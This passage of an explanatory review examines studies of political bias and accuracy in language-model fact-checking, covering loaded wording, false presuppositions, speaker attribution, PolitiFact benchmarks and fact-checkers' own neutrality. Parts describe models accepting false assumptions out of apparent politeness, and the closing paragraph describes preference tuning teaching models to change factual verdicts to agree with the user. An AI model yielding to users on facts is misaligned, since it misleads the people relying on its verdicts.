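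The evidence for political effects is weak. Jakob and colleagues ran 33 tests of political direction across models, prompts and topics. Six results were significant, but the threshold corrected for only two comparisons. Correcting for all 33 tests would lower it to about 0.0015, and only Llama 4 Maverick's overall preference for left-wing wording (p = 0.0002) would remain significant. By contrast, judgmental words had a significant effect in 32 of 33 tests under the original threshold.

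Maverick's preference isn't small, either. If the regression codes a left shift as −1, no shift as 0 and a right shift as 1, replacing a left-wing word with a right-wing one multiplies the odds by 0.76 twice, for a combined factor of about 0.57. That is close to the effect of a judgmental word on Maverick, so the general finding that judgmental words matter more than politics fits the other five models better.

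### Does the fact stay the same?

The method assumes that changing the loaded word doesn't change the factual claim. This may not hold for "Zwangsabgaben" (compulsory levies), which a reader might take to include taxes or the German broadcasting fee. If social contributions rose while those other charges fell, a model could correctly rate one version true and the other false.

Some of the other word pairs differ more clearly in meaning, such as "Altersarmut" (poverty in old age) and "Rente" (pension), or "Steuerbetrug" (tax fraud) and "Steuerflucht" (tax flight). Calling asylum seekers "Wirtschaftsflüchtlinge" (economic refugees) adds a claim about why they came. The reviewers checked whole sentences, so some of these pairs may have contributed few claims or none. But the second reviewer rejected about a fifth of the claims that the first had accepted, which suggests that careful readers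 disagree about when a new wording changes a fact.

Judgmental words are harder still. The dataset replaces "Sozialleistungen" (social benefits) with "Sozialschmarotzerei" (social scrounging). A sentence about how much the state spends on social scrounging gives a budget figure but also implies that the recipients don't deserve the money. Someone who accepts the figure but rejects the implication can't express this with "true" or "false". A model may therefore answer "false" because of the insult, even if it has the figure right.

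Jakob and colleagues suggest instead that models associate emotional language with falsehood because it is rarer in reliable texts. That would be a fault in a fact-checker, because a rude sentence can be accurate. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but neither requires the models to have a political leaning.

All six models also accepted the altered claims less often than the originals, whether the new word leaned left or right. The models may have seen the originals in training, which would make them more familiar. As the researchers mention, the new wording may also sometimes have changed the facts, since altering a true sentence is more likely to make it false than altering a false sentence is to make it true.

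These problems would falsely suggest left-wing bias only if the right-wing replacements were harsher or changed the facts more. The published word list gives some reason for concern, because roughly twice as many of its judgmental replacements lean right as lean left. Jakob and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini may have taken more of its euphemisms from the left and more of its dysphemisms from the right.

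Suppose, for example, that judgmental words lower acceptance by 20 points and politics has no effect. If 40 per cent of the right-wing replacements and 20 per cent of the left-wing ones are judgmental, acceptance falls by 8 points for right-wing wording and 4 for left-wing wording. A simple comparison would then show a 4-point slant to the left, caused entirely by tone.

The regression corrects for this only where the annotators marked the harsh words as judgmental. They didn't mark "Bevölkerungsaustausch" (population replacement), a far-right term that the list pairs with "Flüchtlingsbewegung" (refugee movement), because the instructions covered only judgements recognisable without background knowledge. A model that rejects a claim containing "Bevölkerungsaustausch" may be reacting to the conspiracy theory behind the term.

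The same problem affects studies that compare verdicts on left-wing and right-wing claims in their original wording. If one side's claims are more abusive, a model that rates abusive claims as less credible will look politically biased. Jakob and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation for some reports of political bias, but warn that their results don't show that the models are unbiased.

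### False assumptions inside a question

A user can also put a false claim into a question without stating it outright. For example, "Did voters find out that the party wants to abolish the euro?" assumes that the party does. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. A careful answer corrects the false claim before addressing what voters knew.

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested this with the positions of four German parties on 38 statements from the 2024 Wahl-O-Mat for the European elections. They reversed a party's position and put the false version into questions with verbs such as "find out" and "regret". They asked GPT-4o and small models from Meta and Mistral each of the resulting 882 loaded questions three times. They also asked directly whether each party held a position, to check what the models knew.

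Seven annotators read the answers to the loaded questions. GPT-4o corrected the false assumption in 38.1 per cent of its answers and accepted it in 41.4 per cent. The rest were too vague to classify. Llama 3 8B corrected it in 20.7 per cent and Mistral 7B in 10.4 per cent.

A lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-4o answered 89.5 per cent of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6 per cent when it was no. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people often avoid contradicting each other out of politeness. Truth-bias, the tendency to judge statements true, would also make a model say yes too often.

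GPT-4o's results also differed by party. In the table, GPT-4o "knew" a position if it answered the direct questions correctly in all six attempts. The figures in the third column are calculated from the percentages the researchers report for each level of knowledge.

| Party | Answers that corrected the false assumption | Loaded questions on which GPT-4o knew the position | Corrected all three times when it knew |
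|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 39.9% | 49% | 52% |
| Social Democrats | 26.0% | 31% | 50% |
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 26.1% | 26% | 46% |
| AfD | 60.5% | 69% | 57% |

GPT-4o corrected false assumptions about the far-right AfD far more often than those about the other parties. But it was also much more accurate about the AfD's positions, and when it had a position right, its correction rates were fairly similar across parties.

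GPT-4o corrected the assumption all three times for 44 per cent of the AfD questions and 17 per cent of the CDU/CSU questions. If its knowledge of the CDU/CSU's positions had matched its knowledge of the AfD's, and its correction rate at each level of knowledge had stayed the same, the CDU/CSU figure would have been about 34 per cent. By this estimate, better knowledge of the AfD's positions accounts for around three fifths of the gap between the two parties.

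Some of the gap remains on questions where GPT-4o's direct answers showed little knowledge of a position. In this group, it still corrected all three times for 25 per cent of the AfD questions, compared with 8 per cent for the CDU/CSU and none for the other two parties. However, the AfD figure represents only six of 24 questions.

Lachenmaier and colleagues say the result seems to confirm the widely reported left bias, but they are cautious about this reading. GPT-4o also corrected assumptions about the Left Party more often than those about the two centrist parties. The model may have learned from conversations that people object to statements about controversial parties. The researchers leave open whether a far-left outsider party would produce the same result as the AfD.

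It is also odd to count these corrections as bias against the AfD. Every assumption in the test was false, so correcting it was right and kept the user from being misled about what the party wants. An unfair model would also reject true statements about the AfD more often. The researchers collected answers to loaded questions with true assumptions but didn't analyse them, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o did this.

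### When the assumption is absurd

The same team tested more obvious falsehoods in a companion experiment, reported in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025). The false assumption was always that a leading politician had done something at another party's conference. They asked, for example, whether the AfD resented that its co-chair Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the CDU conference. Llama 3 8B replied that the AfD had taken it badly.

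GPT-4o corrected the assumption in 84.1 per cent of its answers, Llama in 15.6 per cent and Mistral in 2.4 per cent. Plausibility made a large difference, with GPT-4o correcting 94 per cent of assumptions about improbable scenes, such as karaoke, but only 74 per cent of those about ordinary scenes, such as a speech. Wording also affected Llama, which corrected about 21 per cent of the assumptions in plain questions and about 9 per cent when the question contained a word like "possibly".

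GPT-4o's correction rate also depended on which parties were paired. It corrected about 92 per cent of the scenes that paired the AfD with the Left Party or the CDU, 83 per cent of those that paired the Social Democrats with the CDU, and 70 per cent of those that paired the Social Democrats with the Left Party. The mainstream parties refuse to work with the AfD, so an AfD politician speaking at their conferences is especially unlikely. A model with no political leaning could therefore produce these results by judging how probable each scene is. But Sieker and colleagues had no equally improbable pairing without the AfD, so GPT-4o may have reacted to the party itself.

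Both experiments test factual accuracy, since they measure whether a model handles a false statement correctly. They show that a model can have the right information and still fail to challenge a false claim. But two of the three models were small even by 2024 standards, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current chatbots make this mistake.

### Adding a party or a name

In fact-checking, a claim often comes with the speaker's name. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, report a small test of whether information about the speaker changes a model's verdicts. They used 3,547 statements by Democrats and Republicans that fact-checkers had labelled true or false. Models judged each statement with no speaker information, with the speaker's party, with the speaker's name, and with both.

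| Model | Accuracy, statement alone | With party | With name | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.7% | 69.6% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 59.7% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 62.2% | 62.2% | 63.2% | 61.6% |

A party label gave little or no improvement, and made GPT-3.5 worse. One reason is that the label contains little information. Fact-checkers had rated 62 per cent of the Republican statements and 44 per cent of the Democratic ones false. Someone who called every Republican statement false and every Democratic one true would be right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for someone who called every statement false. The shares rated false depend on which statements the fact-checkers chose, so they aren't a reliable guide to either party's honesty.

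With the party label, GPT-3.5 accepted more false statements from both parties. Its accuracy fell by 6.9 points on Republican statements and 1.6 points on Democratic ones. If the label had activated a left lean, GPT-3.5 should have become stricter with Republicans, not more lenient. GPT-4 became slightly more accurate on both parties' statements.

When Llama 2 70B saw the party label, it answered only 1.6 per cent of the Democratic statements, about 23 of 1,440. Its accuracy was 74 per cent with the label and 48 per cent without it, but we can infer almost nothing from this apparent party effect about the 98 per cent of statements it didn't answer with the label.

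Jeoung and colleagues call the test preliminary and make no causal claim. Its main weakness is that the labels were always correct, so a model could use them as clues to who was speaking and what the statement meant. A minimal pair would present the same statement twice, once with each party's label. If a model accepted a statement about unemployment from a Democrat and rejected the identical statement from a Republican, only the label or chance could explain the difference.

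### Agreement with a named speaker

Other attribution experiments keep the text fixed and change the speaker, but they don't have models judge whether a claim is true. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured how far four models agreed with statements generated by language models. Agreement fell in all four when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China". It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 per cent overall and by 24.4 per cent on politics and international relations, compared with statements with no named source.

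Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes a narrower explanation, that the models' ratings depend on whether the statement fits the speaker. One model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 per cent agreement without a source and 0 per cent when it came from "a person from China". The model's written explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position.

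If so, the score doesn't measure what the researchers asked about. It may reflect how unlikely such a person is to say this, with no change in how the model assesses Taiwan. The model's explanation is only a clue to how it produced the score.

### Does the speaker fit the argument?

Loi found similar reasoning about German politicians in an exploratory test. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strength of an argument for keeping the debt brake, Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing. It gave the argument 0.65 out of 1 both without a source and when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a liberal politician known for supporting the limit. The score fell to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to the Social Democrat Saskia Esken, and the model wrote that the position didn't match her party's usual stance.

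A mismatch can also raise a score. In another run, the score for an argument for *reforming* the debt brake rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when Lindner was the source. The model's stated reason was that the economic case must be strong if it could persuade someone so committed to fiscal restraint. Each run took place in a single conversation, so earlier scores may have influenced later ones.

Loi then ran a preregistered study, fixing its design before the results were known. It collected 2,976 ratings from GPT-4o, four newer chat models and an automated evaluator called Jev. Loi attributed opposing arguments to different organisations and submitted each in a separate request. The table shows average ratings from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for two arguments about AI policy, attributed to an anti-war group and a Republican student organisation.

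| | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

A fixed dislike of one organisation would lower its scores by the same amount for both arguments. A difference in quality between the arguments would change both organisations' scores together. Neither can explain why the gap between the organisations was large for one argument and almost absent for the other. The measure that captures this is the interaction, the first difference minus the second:

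(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.30

An anti-war group arguing from national security is unexpected, so the result fits the idea that models penalise a mismatch between speaker and argument. But mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also responded differently to the AfD and the Young Liberals, whom Loi had placed on the same side of the debt-brake debate. GPT-4o showed only small interactions throughout. The study didn't vary an organisation's expertise or fame separately from its expected position, and either might matter.

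Loi thinks it is sensible for models to consider who is making a claim and what they gain by it when nobody can check the claim directly. An environmental group that concedes a benefit of nuclear power gives better evidence than a power company that asserts the same thing. But doubts about whether a group really made an argument shouldn't lower the score for the argument's strength.

These ratings measure persuasiveness, and a strong argument can rest on a false claim. If models reached fact-checking verdicts the same way, they would doubt a conservative who stated a fact that helps the left, and a progressive who stated one that helps the right. Such errors would depend on the speaker without favouring either side overall. A test that used only typical claims from each party would miss them, because every claim would match its speaker's politics.

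### Which news outlets do models trust?

The outlet that published an article may also influence a model that uses the article to check a claim. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B rate the credibility and political bias of 27 American and 20 German outlets. It compared their ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose staff rate outlets, and with surveys of people from different political camps.

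These are the American outlets' rank correlations for credibility, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| | Experts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | −0.47 |

The models agree more with Democrats than with Republicans about which outlets deserve trust, but so do the experts, by a wider margin. A model that simply followed the experts would therefore agree more with Democrats, whatever its own political leaning. In Germany, the models again agreed closely with the experts (0.86 to 0.93), while their agreement with the political camps varied. Llama's credibility ratings were slightly closer to the conservative right's than to the liberal left's.

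The models may have repeated the experts' ratings from their training data instead of assessing the outlets independently. Media Bias/Fact Check or a similar site appeared in 1.8 per cent of GPT-OSS's explanations. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore warn against taking the high correlations as proof of good judgement. A model that repeats the experts' ratings also repeats any political slant in them.

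Reliable newspapers can make mistakes and unreliable websites can report correct figures, so an outlet's credibility doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. To measure how an outlet's politics affect a model's verdicts, researchers could show the model the same article under the names of a left-wing and a right-wing outlet with equal records for accuracy, and ask each time whether the article's central claim is true.

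## Accuracy on real political claims, compared by party

A model that labels more Republican than Democratic claims false isn't necessarily biased, because more of the Republican claims may be false. In an invented example, a left-wing party and a right-wing party each make 100 claims, of which 40 and 60 respectively are false. A checker catches 90 per cent of each party's false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of its true ones, so it labels 42 left-wing and 58 right-wing claims false despite being equally accurate for both parties. If it instead wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the right-wing party's true claims, it would label 62 of that party's claims false.

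| | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 42 |
| Right-wing party, same error rates | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58 |
| Right-wing party, 20% of true claims flagged | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62 |

With equal error rates, the checker flags 16 more right-wing claims than left-wing ones, entirely because the claims themselves differ. Carry-over would appear as unequal error rates, as in the last row. There, the checker is twice as likely to flag a true claim from the right as one from the left, but the number of right-wing claims it flags rises only from 58 to 62, so someone who compared only the totals could easily miss the unequal error rates.

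A checker with equal error rates for both parties can still be unfair by another measure, the share of its flags that are wrong. In the first two rows, 14 per cent of the flags against the left-wing party are wrong (6 of 42), compared with 7 per cent of those against the right-wing party (4 of 58). If one party makes more false claims, a checker that sometimes flags true claims can't be equal on both measures. Error rates are still the better test for carry-over, because they don't automatically change with the number of false claims each party makes.

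### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest benchmark of chatbots on real political claims. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, tested on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each prompt gave the claim and the name of whoever made it. The model chose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on fire", or answered "Not enough information".

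The table shows the share of claims on which a model chose the same label as PolitiFact. The curated summaries are short versions of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, the researchers' system retrieved the six most similar summaries.

| Model | Claim alone | With web search | With curated summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
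| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | – | 85% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | – | 85% | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | – | 87% | – |

PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the claims "False", so a program that always answered "False" would have scored 31 per cent. Most of the standard models scored lower when given only the claim.

DeVerna and colleagues found that reasoning models scored slightly higher than similar standard models, by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the six labels equal weight. Google's reasoning model scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76, but Gemini's search versions did slightly worse than the versions without search and almost never cited a web page.

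The six-label scale makes the models look less accurate than they would on a true-or-false test. PolitiFact uses "Pants on fire" for a false claim that is also ridiculous, so a model that labels such a claim "False" is marked wrong even though it has recognised that the claim is false. With web search and the curated summaries, GPT-4o matched 64 per cent of the "Pants on fire" labels, compared with 98 per cent of the "False" labels.

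### Finding the answer or working it out

The gain from curated summaries is less impressive than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98 per cent of the claims. A model could therefore score well by recognising the matching summary and copying its verdict.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. Their experiment shows that a model can match a claim to a published fact-check, but not that it could reach the same verdict from budget tables or court records, as a fact-checker must do with a new claim.

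Web search raises the same difficulty. In 46 per cent of its answers, GPT-4o's search version linked to the PolitiFact article that supplied the correct label. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, avoids this by questioning chatbots shortly before it publishes an article. In 2026 it found that Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT models made several errors, including wrongly saying that pictures and footage were from Iran or Israel.

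Newer chatbots still make many factual mistakes about politics. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported that Forum AI had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

### No breakdown by party

DeVerna and colleagues break down the models' performance by label and by year, but not by the speaker's party, so their results don't show whether the models judged one party's claims more harshly. Others could make that comparison, since PolitiFact records who made each claim and the researchers have released their data. They would also need to run the models again without the speakers' names, to tell whether a gap between the parties came from the names or the claims.

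A newer model also recognised false claims more reliably than true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, and counted scores above a threshold as "false". The model correctly classified 92 per cent of the false and mostly false claims, but only 52 per cent of the true and mostly true ones. For the full-sized model, the figures were 91 per cent and 66 per cent.

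GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged nearly half the true claims. Unequal treatment of the parties would do the most obvious damage through this kind of error, but the model's results don't show which party's claims were wrongly flagged. Some comparisons by party exist for posts on X, but no one seems to have published error rates by model and party for PolitiFact's much larger archive.

### Which sources the models cited

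DeVerna and colleagues looked for a political slant in the sources that OpenAI's search models cited. The models cited PolitiFact most often, and other common sources included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99 per cent of the rated sources were generally credible by the standards of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites.

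The researchers scored a site's political leaning by who had shared links to it on Twitter. The score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared them, to +1, if only Republicans did. The citations leaned Democratic, with a peak at −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score. The lean remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact.

This score describes a site's audience. If Democrats share fact-checks more often than Republicans, a fact-checking site gets a left-leaning score regardless of its content. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the models, their search systems or the supply of reliable sources. If most of the reliable pages about a claim have left-leaning audiences, a model that picked reliable pages at random would still produce left-leaning citations.

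A left-leaning list of citations could still affect verdicts, for instance if the cited outlets covered the evidence against right-wing claims more thoroughly than the evidence for them. To find out, researchers would have to compare error rates on each party's claims with and without those sources. For now, the citations are a reason to look for unequal errors. They may also make conservative users less willing to trust a correct verdict.

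### Errors on disputed economic questions

The best recent comparison of errors by political side uses research findings instead of politicians' claims. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected cause-and-effect results from leading economics and finance journals. They focused on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring.

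Four language models judged what each side would expect, without seeing the published results. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of these judgements, and one accepted 94 per cent of them and the other 98 per cent. The published result matched one side's expectation on 878 questions. Twenty models then read the context of each study and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, insignificant or mixed.

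| | Correct when the result fits the pro-government view | Correct when it fits the pro-market view |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 models | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the result fitted the pro-government view. When Lee and colleagues matched the questions for topic and difficulty, the average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so harder questions on the pro-market side don't seem to be the main reason. The gap was widest on healthcare, at 20.2 points, and only 1.0 point on trade. Several of the newest models had no gap or a small one in the other direction, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

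This looks like carry-over, but a model with no political preference could produce much the same gap. The published result fitted the pro-government view on 57.7 per cent of the 878 questions. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two possible answers, and that a model knows 30 per cent of them and guesses the rest in that same proportion. Its accuracy would be

pro-government results: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4%

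pro-market results: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6%

These are almost exactly the averages Lee and colleagues found. From the gap in accuracy alone, then, we can't tell a political leaning from a reasonable guess about what economists usually find, though the match doesn't prove that the models guess this way.

Lee and colleagues also report a measure that handles this problem better:

directional bias = 100 × (pro-government errors − pro-market errors) / all errors

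The guessing model would make about 150 errors in each direction, so its directional bias would be zero. The real models averaged +2.3 if closed and +7.3 if open. The closed models therefore made only about two more pro-government errors than pro-market ones out of every 100 errors. There may be some slant beyond informed guessing, especially in the open models, but it is much smaller than a 10-point gap suggests.

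Instruction tuning seems to increase the accuracy gap between parties. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the gap was 9.9 points before tuning and 20.3 after, and the directional bias rose from +1.9 to +16.9. This resembles the pattern on opinion questions, where tuning usually strengthened a weak existing lean.

### Guessing from a party's record

A model that fact-checks politicians could also guess from each party's past results, such as the shares of statements rated false in Jeoung and colleagues' dataset (62 per cent for Republicans and 44 per cent for Democrats). Suppose a model correctly classifies half of each party's statements and guesses on the rest, calling them false at these rates. It would wrongly label 31 per cent of true Republican statements and 22 per cent of true Democratic ones as false. It would also miss 28 per cent of false Democratic statements and 19 per cent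 of false Republican ones.

If a model had a statistical habit of doubting true statements because Republicans made them, Republicans would have good reason to call this unfair. But teaching the model conservative opinions wouldn't remove the habit, so unequal error rates alone can't show that a model's political leaning is the cause.

Judging a claim by its speaker is especially risky because PolitiFact's archive isn't a random sample of what politicians say. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) gives the example of a speaker who makes a few controversial false statements and many uncontroversial true ones. PolitiFact checks the false ones, and a model trained on the archive learns to associate the speaker with false claims. The model may then score well on other PolitiFact claims but do badly on the speaker's ordinary statements.

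### Mistakes that aren't verdicts

*Directional Hallucinations* (2026) examined a different kind of factual error, the content that models make up when answering questions about news articles. A classifier labelled the politics of fabrications from four models. For right-leaning articles, 63 per cent of the fabrications labelled left- or right-leaning were left-leaning, with shares ranging from 60 per cent for Llama to 66 per cent for DeepSeek.

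The models also invented more when the article leaned left. The result for right-leaning articles depends heavily on the classifier. If it tends to label bland text as left-leaning, as some judge models do, it could label harmless padding as a leftward drift. It would help to compare how often it labels the models' accurate answers as left-leaning.

Lachenmaier and colleagues found that GPT-4o was wrong about some positions of Germany's left-leaning parties, but they recorded no such errors for the Christian Democrats or the AfD. This doesn't fit the idea that GPT-4o is generally less accurate about the right, although identifying a party's positions is different from judging whether its claims are true.

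### Classifiers and right-leaning publishers

The clearest evidence of unequal error rates comes from a different kind of system. For *Yesterday's News* (2024), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained DeBERTa, a small model similar to RoBERTa, to sort news articles into reliable and unreliable. They collected 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for reliability and political leaning. The table gives estimated error rates, adjusted for other differences such as how many of a publisher's articles were in the training data.

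| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles from reliable publishers, wrongly flagged | 14% | 7% | 21% |
| Articles from questionable publishers, missed | 54% | 54% | 69% |

The classifier wrongly flagged reliable right-leaning publishers 1.5 times as often as reliable left-leaning ones and three times as often as reliable centrist ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that models like theirs discriminate against publishers of one political group.

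However, the second row shows that the classifier also missed more of the articles from questionable right-leaning publishers. A classifier that was simply harder on the right would have caught more of them. This one seems to have had trouble telling reliable and unreliable right-leaning publishers apart, so it made more mistakes of both kinds.

Another of their experiments suggests that a classifier needs examples from both left- and right-leaning publishers. When they trained it without right-leaning publishers and then tested it on those publishers, its score fell from 0.56 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they left out left-leaning publishers instead, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

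*Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) notes that lists of unreliable websites tend to contain more far-right sites than far-left ones. A system trained on such a list may become good at finding unreliable conservative sites but overlook harmful ones on the left.

### Why a chatbot may make different errors

Like RoBERTa in the partisan news experiment, DeBERTa learned from labelled texts and had no access to evidence. The researchers gave it only the beginning of each article and removed the publisher's references to itself, which left features such as topic, vocabulary and tone.

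The classifier was also trained on ratings of publishers, not of individual articles. When Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 of the articles, they found only 30 that probably or almost certainly lacked credibility. Of those, 26 came from questionable or conspiracy-minded publishers, but such publishers print ordinary news too. Some of the articles counted as misses by the classifier were therefore probably accurate articles from publishers with bad reputations.

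Chatbots have much more background knowledge than trained classifiers. On a balanced set of 28,000 articles, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52 and the trained classifier 0.41. The reasoning models' written steps often mentioned the people and organisations quoted in an article and how reliable they were. This knowledge may help a chatbot recognise a trustworthy conservative newspaper that a classifier would flag for its style, but the chatbot could also rely on a source's reputation instead of the facts. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't split the chatbots' errors by political leaning, so the 21 per cent figure isn't an estimate for chatbots.

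### Do fact-checkers treat the parties evenly?

All these error rates are accurate only if the reference labels are right. American conservatives have long argued that fact-checkers favour Democrats, both in choosing whom and what to check and in rating the claims they choose.

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) tested part of the first charge in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* by counting how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. They included the many members PolitiFact never checked, while earlier research had often looked only at politicians who had received fact-checks.

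Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more fact-checks a year than comparable Democrats, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.16, so there was no clear difference. Prominence mattered far more than party. Party leaders received about two extra checks a year, and members who were in the news more often also received more. A fifth of the members received 90 per cent of all checks. PolitiFact checked Senator Bernie Sanders more often than the members from 22 states combined.

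Greene and colleagues didn't examine the ratings, and they say bias there remains possible. Their count also can't show which statements PolitiFact picked. If PolitiFact checked ten statements from each of two senators, but chose one's most careless remarks and the other's most careful, the count would still be even.

The study covers only Congress, so it leaves out Donald Trump, the person PolitiFact has checked most. Graham (2025), a conservative media critic, quotes PolitiFact's Ellen Hine as acknowledging 1,124 checks of Trump. Hine said PolitiFact tries to choose facts from all sides without keeping count, but more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. That rule is defensible for a newsroom, but it is another reason not to treat a politician's share of false ratings as a measure of honesty.

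Critics often compare these shares anyway. NewsBusters' *Zero Lies!* (2026) counted PolitiFact's ratings of officials in the first quarter of 2026, and a column in Jewish World Review did the same for May and June.

| Rated "Mostly false" or worse | Republican officials | Democratic officials |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 22 of 32 | 0 of 11 |
| May–June 2026 | 15 of 18 | 8 of 16 |

The gap is large in both periods, but the Democratic figure rose from zero to half within months, so the counts are too small to be a reliable basis for any conclusion. As in the invented example at the start of this section, the gap also has several possible explanations. Republicans may have made more false claims, or PolitiFact may have picked more of their false claims to check or rated Republicans more harshly.

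*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. False statements were 88.1 per cent more likely than true ones to mention a Democratic politician and 26.5 per cent less likely to mention a Republican. The false statements that mentioned politicians were also more likely to favour Republicans.

Again, this could be because more false attacks on Democrats circulate or because fact-checkers are more inclined to check them. Either way, a model trained on these statements could learn that a claim naming a Democrat is probably false. It would then label true criticism of Democrats as false more often than true criticism of Republicans. Comparing results by the speaker's party could miss part of this effect, because many of the claims come from anonymous posts.

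### What skewed labels do to an error gap

Labels that are unfair to the right can make a model look biased in the right's favor. In the invented example, the right-wing party made 60 false claims and 40 true ones. If fact-checkers wrongly rate 10 of the true claims false, a researcher who trusts the labels counts 70 false claims and 30 true ones.

The table compares two models. The first gets 10 per cent of claims of either kind wrong, and its errors are unrelated to the fact-checkers' mistakes. The second copies the fact-checkers' verdicts.

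| | Error rate against the facts | Error rate against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model, false claims missed | 10% | 21% |
| Independent model, true claims flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Copying model, false claims missed | 0% | 0% |
| Copying model, true claims flagged | 25% | 0% |

The independent model flags 54 of the 60 claims that are actually false and one of the 10 true claims mislabelled as false. It therefore flags 55 of the 70 claims labelled false, so it seems to miss 21 per cent of the right's false claims. If the labels for the left-wing party are correct, the model misses only 10 per cent of that party's false claims, and a researcher would conclude that it is more lenient towards the right. The copying model gets a perfect score against these labels, even though it wrongly flags a quarter of the right's true claims.

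The most accurate systems on the PolitiFact benchmark were given PolitiFact's verdicts, which are also the benchmark's answer key. If those verdicts are slanted, the systems reproduce the slant, and a table of their errors by party would not reveal it. The systems are as accurate as they seem only if the verdicts are fair, which the benchmark can't test.

The choice of claims can distort the comparison even when every label is correct. The error rates shift if one party's false claims are easier to spot, but not if there are just more of them. Suppose a model catches 95 per cent of blatant falsehoods and 65 per cent of subtle ones, regardless of party. If 80 per cent of one party's false claims are blatant and 40 per cent of the other's are, the model catches 89 per cent of the first party's false claims and 77 per cent of the second's, a 12-point gap due only to the choice of claims.

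Researchers could guard against this by matching the two parties' claims for topic and difficulty, as Lee and colleagues did with economic findings. They could also have people with different politics label the same claims without seeing who made them, and compare the models only on claims where those people agree. This would leave out some of the most disputed claims, where a model's leaning might matter most.

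## Yielding to the user on questions of fact

A fact-checker can have equal error rates for both parties and still mislead their voters if it changes its verdicts to agree with whoever is asking. Preference tuning can train a model to do this when raters favour replies that agree with a mistaken user, perhaps because the raters share the mistake or find corrections unfriendly.

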